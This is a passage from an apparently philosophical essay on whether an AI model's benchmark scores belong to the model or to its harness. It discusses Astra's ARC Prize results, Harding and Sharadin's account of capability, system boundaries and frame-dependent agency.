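One way to describe the two scores is that Astra could play the games all along and the Standard harness hid part of its ability. As described, the Provider Adapter adds no knowledge of the games and only preserves more of what the model has seen and thought. If somebody erased a chess player's train of thought after every move, she would play badly, but we wouldn't say she had become a worse player. But the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. If knowing what to write down is part of the skill, Astra is less skilled than its higher score suggests.

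Astra and the Provider Adapter can also be described as a new system, which achieved the 99.9 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes further in its headline and credits the harness. But no model can play these games without some harness, so the 62.7 per cent came from a combination too. The higher score also depended on the model, since Sol scored only 38.3 per cent with similar features, though on a different set of games.

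Another possible answer is that the harness did part of the task, and in some cases this is clearly right. The Decoder reports that, with a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The people who built that harness had evidently solved part of the familiar game. ARC Prize originally excluded such harnesses from its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than the builders'. The Provider Adapter, however, worked across many games, so it seems to have handled some of the remembering but none of the strategy.

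The division of labour is less clear with a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run programs. In a maze with guards and patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and another to model the patrols. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad. That is a fair rule for comparing Astra with people, but Astra wrote the programs itself, so it deserves credit for the results even if it needed the programs to achieve them.

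Experiments can reveal more about what each part contributes. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) measures a model's performance on a task in three conditions: when the model handles the earlier steps itself, when the tester supplies them correctly, and when the tester supplies them wrongly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 60 per cent with its own notes, 95 per cent with an expert's notes and 30 per cent with false ones. Most of its failures would then come from its notes rather than its choice of moves.

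We still wouldn't know what share of the success is due to the notes. Better memory added 25 points to Sol's score and 36 to Astra's, so its contribution seems to depend on the model that uses it. Asking how much of Astra's 98.6 per cent is due to the harness is like asking how much of a field's area is due to its length. Supporters of all three descriptions can accept every score, and they disagree mostly about what the name "Astra" covers.

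### What it is for a model to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from philosophical accounts of human abilities. A woman sitting in an office can swim if she would succeed when she tried. Similarly, a model has a capability, roughly, when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". "Tried" is in quotation marks because they don't assume that models are agents. The condition matters because a model that answers a sum with a poem may not have been "trying" to add, so its response doesn't show that it can't.

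To test such a claim, someone has to choose the questions and decide what counts as success. Harding and Sharadin imagine testing whether Kevin can recognise forged Ming vases. If the test contains only Yuan vases, it is evidence of his ability with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. Success usually means giving the right answer, but Harding and Sharadin also allow criteria that concern a model's internal states, such as whether it represents a certain property of the input. Their account therefore allows both functional and structural tests.

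Harding and Sharadin then ask what "the model" refers to. The core of a language model is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and scores every possible next token. To produce text, it also needs a program that divides text into tokens and a rule for using the scores to choose the next token. A commercial service may also add hidden instructions, content filters and links to other programs. They count only the core function as the model and treat everything else as background conditions.

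Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary of a model as largely a convention. They suggest counting a feature as part of the model to the extent that it stays the same in every evaluation. They also say that very complex additions may amount to a new model.

ARC Prize tested Astra with different harnesses, so by this rule none of them is part of Astra. Both scores measure the same model under different conditions. But if every tester had used the Provider Adapter, its memory would have counted as part of Astra, and the first tester to switch it off would have changed what "Astra" meant. This is harmless in a convention about names, but it means we can't use the rule to determine which part produced a given score.

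### How much help is too much

If everything around the model is a background condition, there has to be some limit on what the background may supply. Otherwise a model could "solve" any problem by copying the answer from its prompt.

The amount of help a model receives is a poor guide to which system has the capability. Suppose someone asks a model for the parity of a 20-bit string. The answer is a single bit, so a helper who has seen the string can reveal it by writing "Please answer" for 0 and "Answer, please" for 1. A model that could decode this would always be right without examining the string. If the helper must choose one prompt before seeing any strings, the prompt can't encode the answer this way. A fixed prompt can explain how to count the 1s, but a short one can't list the answers for all 1,048,576 strings.

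| Addition | What it supplies | What has the capability |
|---|---|---|
| The same advice in every prompt | A reminder of the method | The model, when given the advice |
| Space to write down intermediate results | Memory | The model with its working space |
| Training on examples | Possibly the method | The retrained model |
| A program that computes parity | The method and the computation | The model and program together |
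| A prompt that gives away the answer | The answer | The helper |

One way to check these verdicts is to replace the model with a much weaker one. If the results hardly change, the addition probably supplied most of the capability. For example, a weak model will do as well as a strong one if it can pass a string to the parity program, but it may gain little from a blank page.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model can acquire only through training. It counts a capability as present only if performance is clearly above a baseline on average, across similar questions and prompts, and survives small changes of wording. Suppose a model computes parity correctly 95 per cent of the time with one wording and 50 per cent of the time with nineteen others. Its average is about 52 per cent, barely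 better than guessing, even though one prompt brings out a real capability. That capability might as well be absent for a user who doesn't know the prompt, but someone who wants to know what the model could do in expert hands should count it.

A capability that appears after training sometimes comes partly from the original model. If a model can learn to find the parity of any 20-bit string from twenty examples, the answers in those examples supplied only 20 bits of information. The model must have supplied the rest, if only through a tendency to find that kind of rule. If it needs a million examples, the training may have supplied nearly everything. There is no obvious point between these cases at which the capability stops belonging to the original model.

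Harding and Sharadin's convention identifies a model by its architecture and parameters, which gives a sharp line between one model and another. Strictly, changing a single weight produces a different model, but adding a book-length prompt does not. The line is useful for keeping records but is a poor guide to how much help the model had.

### Fixing the boundary before comparing

Sunehag's rule for comparing systems is to choose the system boundary first and keep it fixed. In many AI systems, a controller program writes a prompt, asks the model for an answer, checks the answer and decides whether to try again. Writing the prompt counts towards the system's work if the boundary encloses both the controller and the model, but the prompt is an outside input if the boundary encloses only the model.

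Breaking the rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A finds the right answer in 40 per cent of attempts and model B in 10 per cent (success rates from an example by Sunehag). Suppose also that a controller can make up to 22 independent attempts and always recognises a right answer.

| Inside the boundary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone, with one attempt | 40% | 10% |
| The model and the controller | Over 99.9% | 90% |

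A is better in both rows, but anyone who compared A alone with B with its controller attached would see 40 per cent against 90 and choose B.

People made a similar mistake when Astra came out. A widely repeated comparison set its 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, which published the comparison itself, points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with that harness, which is still eight times Sol's score. OpenAI also quoted ARC Prize's president as saying that Astra surpassed the human baseline for efficiency on 96 per cent of levels. The quotation doesn't mention a harness, but the figure comes from runs with the Provider Adapter.

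The boundary also determines whether stored knowledge counts as part of the system. In *RELIC*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had teams of AI coding agents write rules for working together, then gave some of the rules to new agents working on a new product. The product's measured correctness was 25.4 per cent without the rules, 34.6 per cent when the new agents could read them, and 41.2 per cent when software also enforced them. The rules are part of what the system has learned if the boundary encloses the organisation, but outside help if it encloses only one agent.

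### Whether agency depends on a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that the boundary is only one of the choices an observer has to make. They start from a common account in which an agent is separate from its surroundings, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each condition depends on a prior commitment, and they call the set of four commitments a reference frame.

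- The boundary can go in several places. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person using a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the world. With a neural network that learns to act, we can count all its layers as the agent or only the last few. The last few receive the earlier layers' output as their observations, so the best policy for them may be different.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes. There are cases in which one plausible choice identifies an agent and another doesn't.
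- Any system can be described as having a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, so we need some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- A policy that gives different actions for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts. If it always gives the same action for the same input, we can also call it a fixed rule that never adapts.

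Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later work. They also leave open how to choose a frame, and they say that the relationship between agency and intelligence is not yet well understood. Their argument still matters for functional definitions of intelligence, because many of these definitions begin with an agent and an environment. Legg and Hutter's measure, for example, adds up the rewards an agent receives, so someone must separate the agent from its environment before calculating it.

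Capability can be relative in this way and still be a matter of fact. A train passenger is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both speeds are facts. Likewise, it is a fact that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one arrangement and 99.9 per cent in another. Disturbing a system can also rule out some proposed goals, as with the candle held near a thermostat's sensor.

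The comparison with speed has a limit. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one of the passenger's speeds into the other, but no formula converts a score from one harness into a score from another. Stating the frame prevents a misunderstanding, but we need another test to learn how the system would perform in a different frame.

Critics might also worry that a wide enough boundary could make anything intelligent. A grandmaster and a rock, treated as one system, play superb chess. Craver's test for the parts of a mechanism excludes the rock, because changing the rock makes no difference to the chess. The test is less able to exclude oxygen, which the grandmaster needs, or Astra's electricity supply. To leave these out, we have to treat them as background conditions, and what counts as background depends on the purpose of the comparison. For example, ARC Prize uses a shared harness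 when comparing models, while an office choosing software needs to know how the complete product performs.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but these examples suggest that it often isn't. Several boundaries may be reasonable, but usually only a few of them suit a given purpose. Frame-dependence therefore doesn't refute functional definitions, but it does mean that "How capable is Astra?" has no single answer until someone says which system the question is about.

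### Parts lists need boundaries too

Defining intelligence by components doesn't avoid this problem, because we still have to decide which system's parts to list. For example, LeCun's proposed architecture includes a module for short-term memory. Whether Astra has anything similar depends on whether we count only its weights or also the store that keeps its reasoning between requests. Similarly, a list of the room controller's parts could include only the three devices or also the air that completes the loop.

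Criteria based on processing also depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. In Block's example, Jones plays chess by copying the moves of two grandmasters. If the system is Jones alone, the process behind his chess is copying, but if it also includes the grandmasters, the process includes a great deal of expert thought.

Adams and Aizawa's approach might allow researchers to set the boundary by structure. They would first identify the kinds of process that count as thinking, then draw the line around wherever those processes occur. This would be an advantage over a functional definition if researchers agreed on which processes count. Even then, the line might enclose something that can do very little by itself. In Astra's case, it would probably go around the core function, which can't play a game or even receive a typed question until someone adds Astra's other parts.
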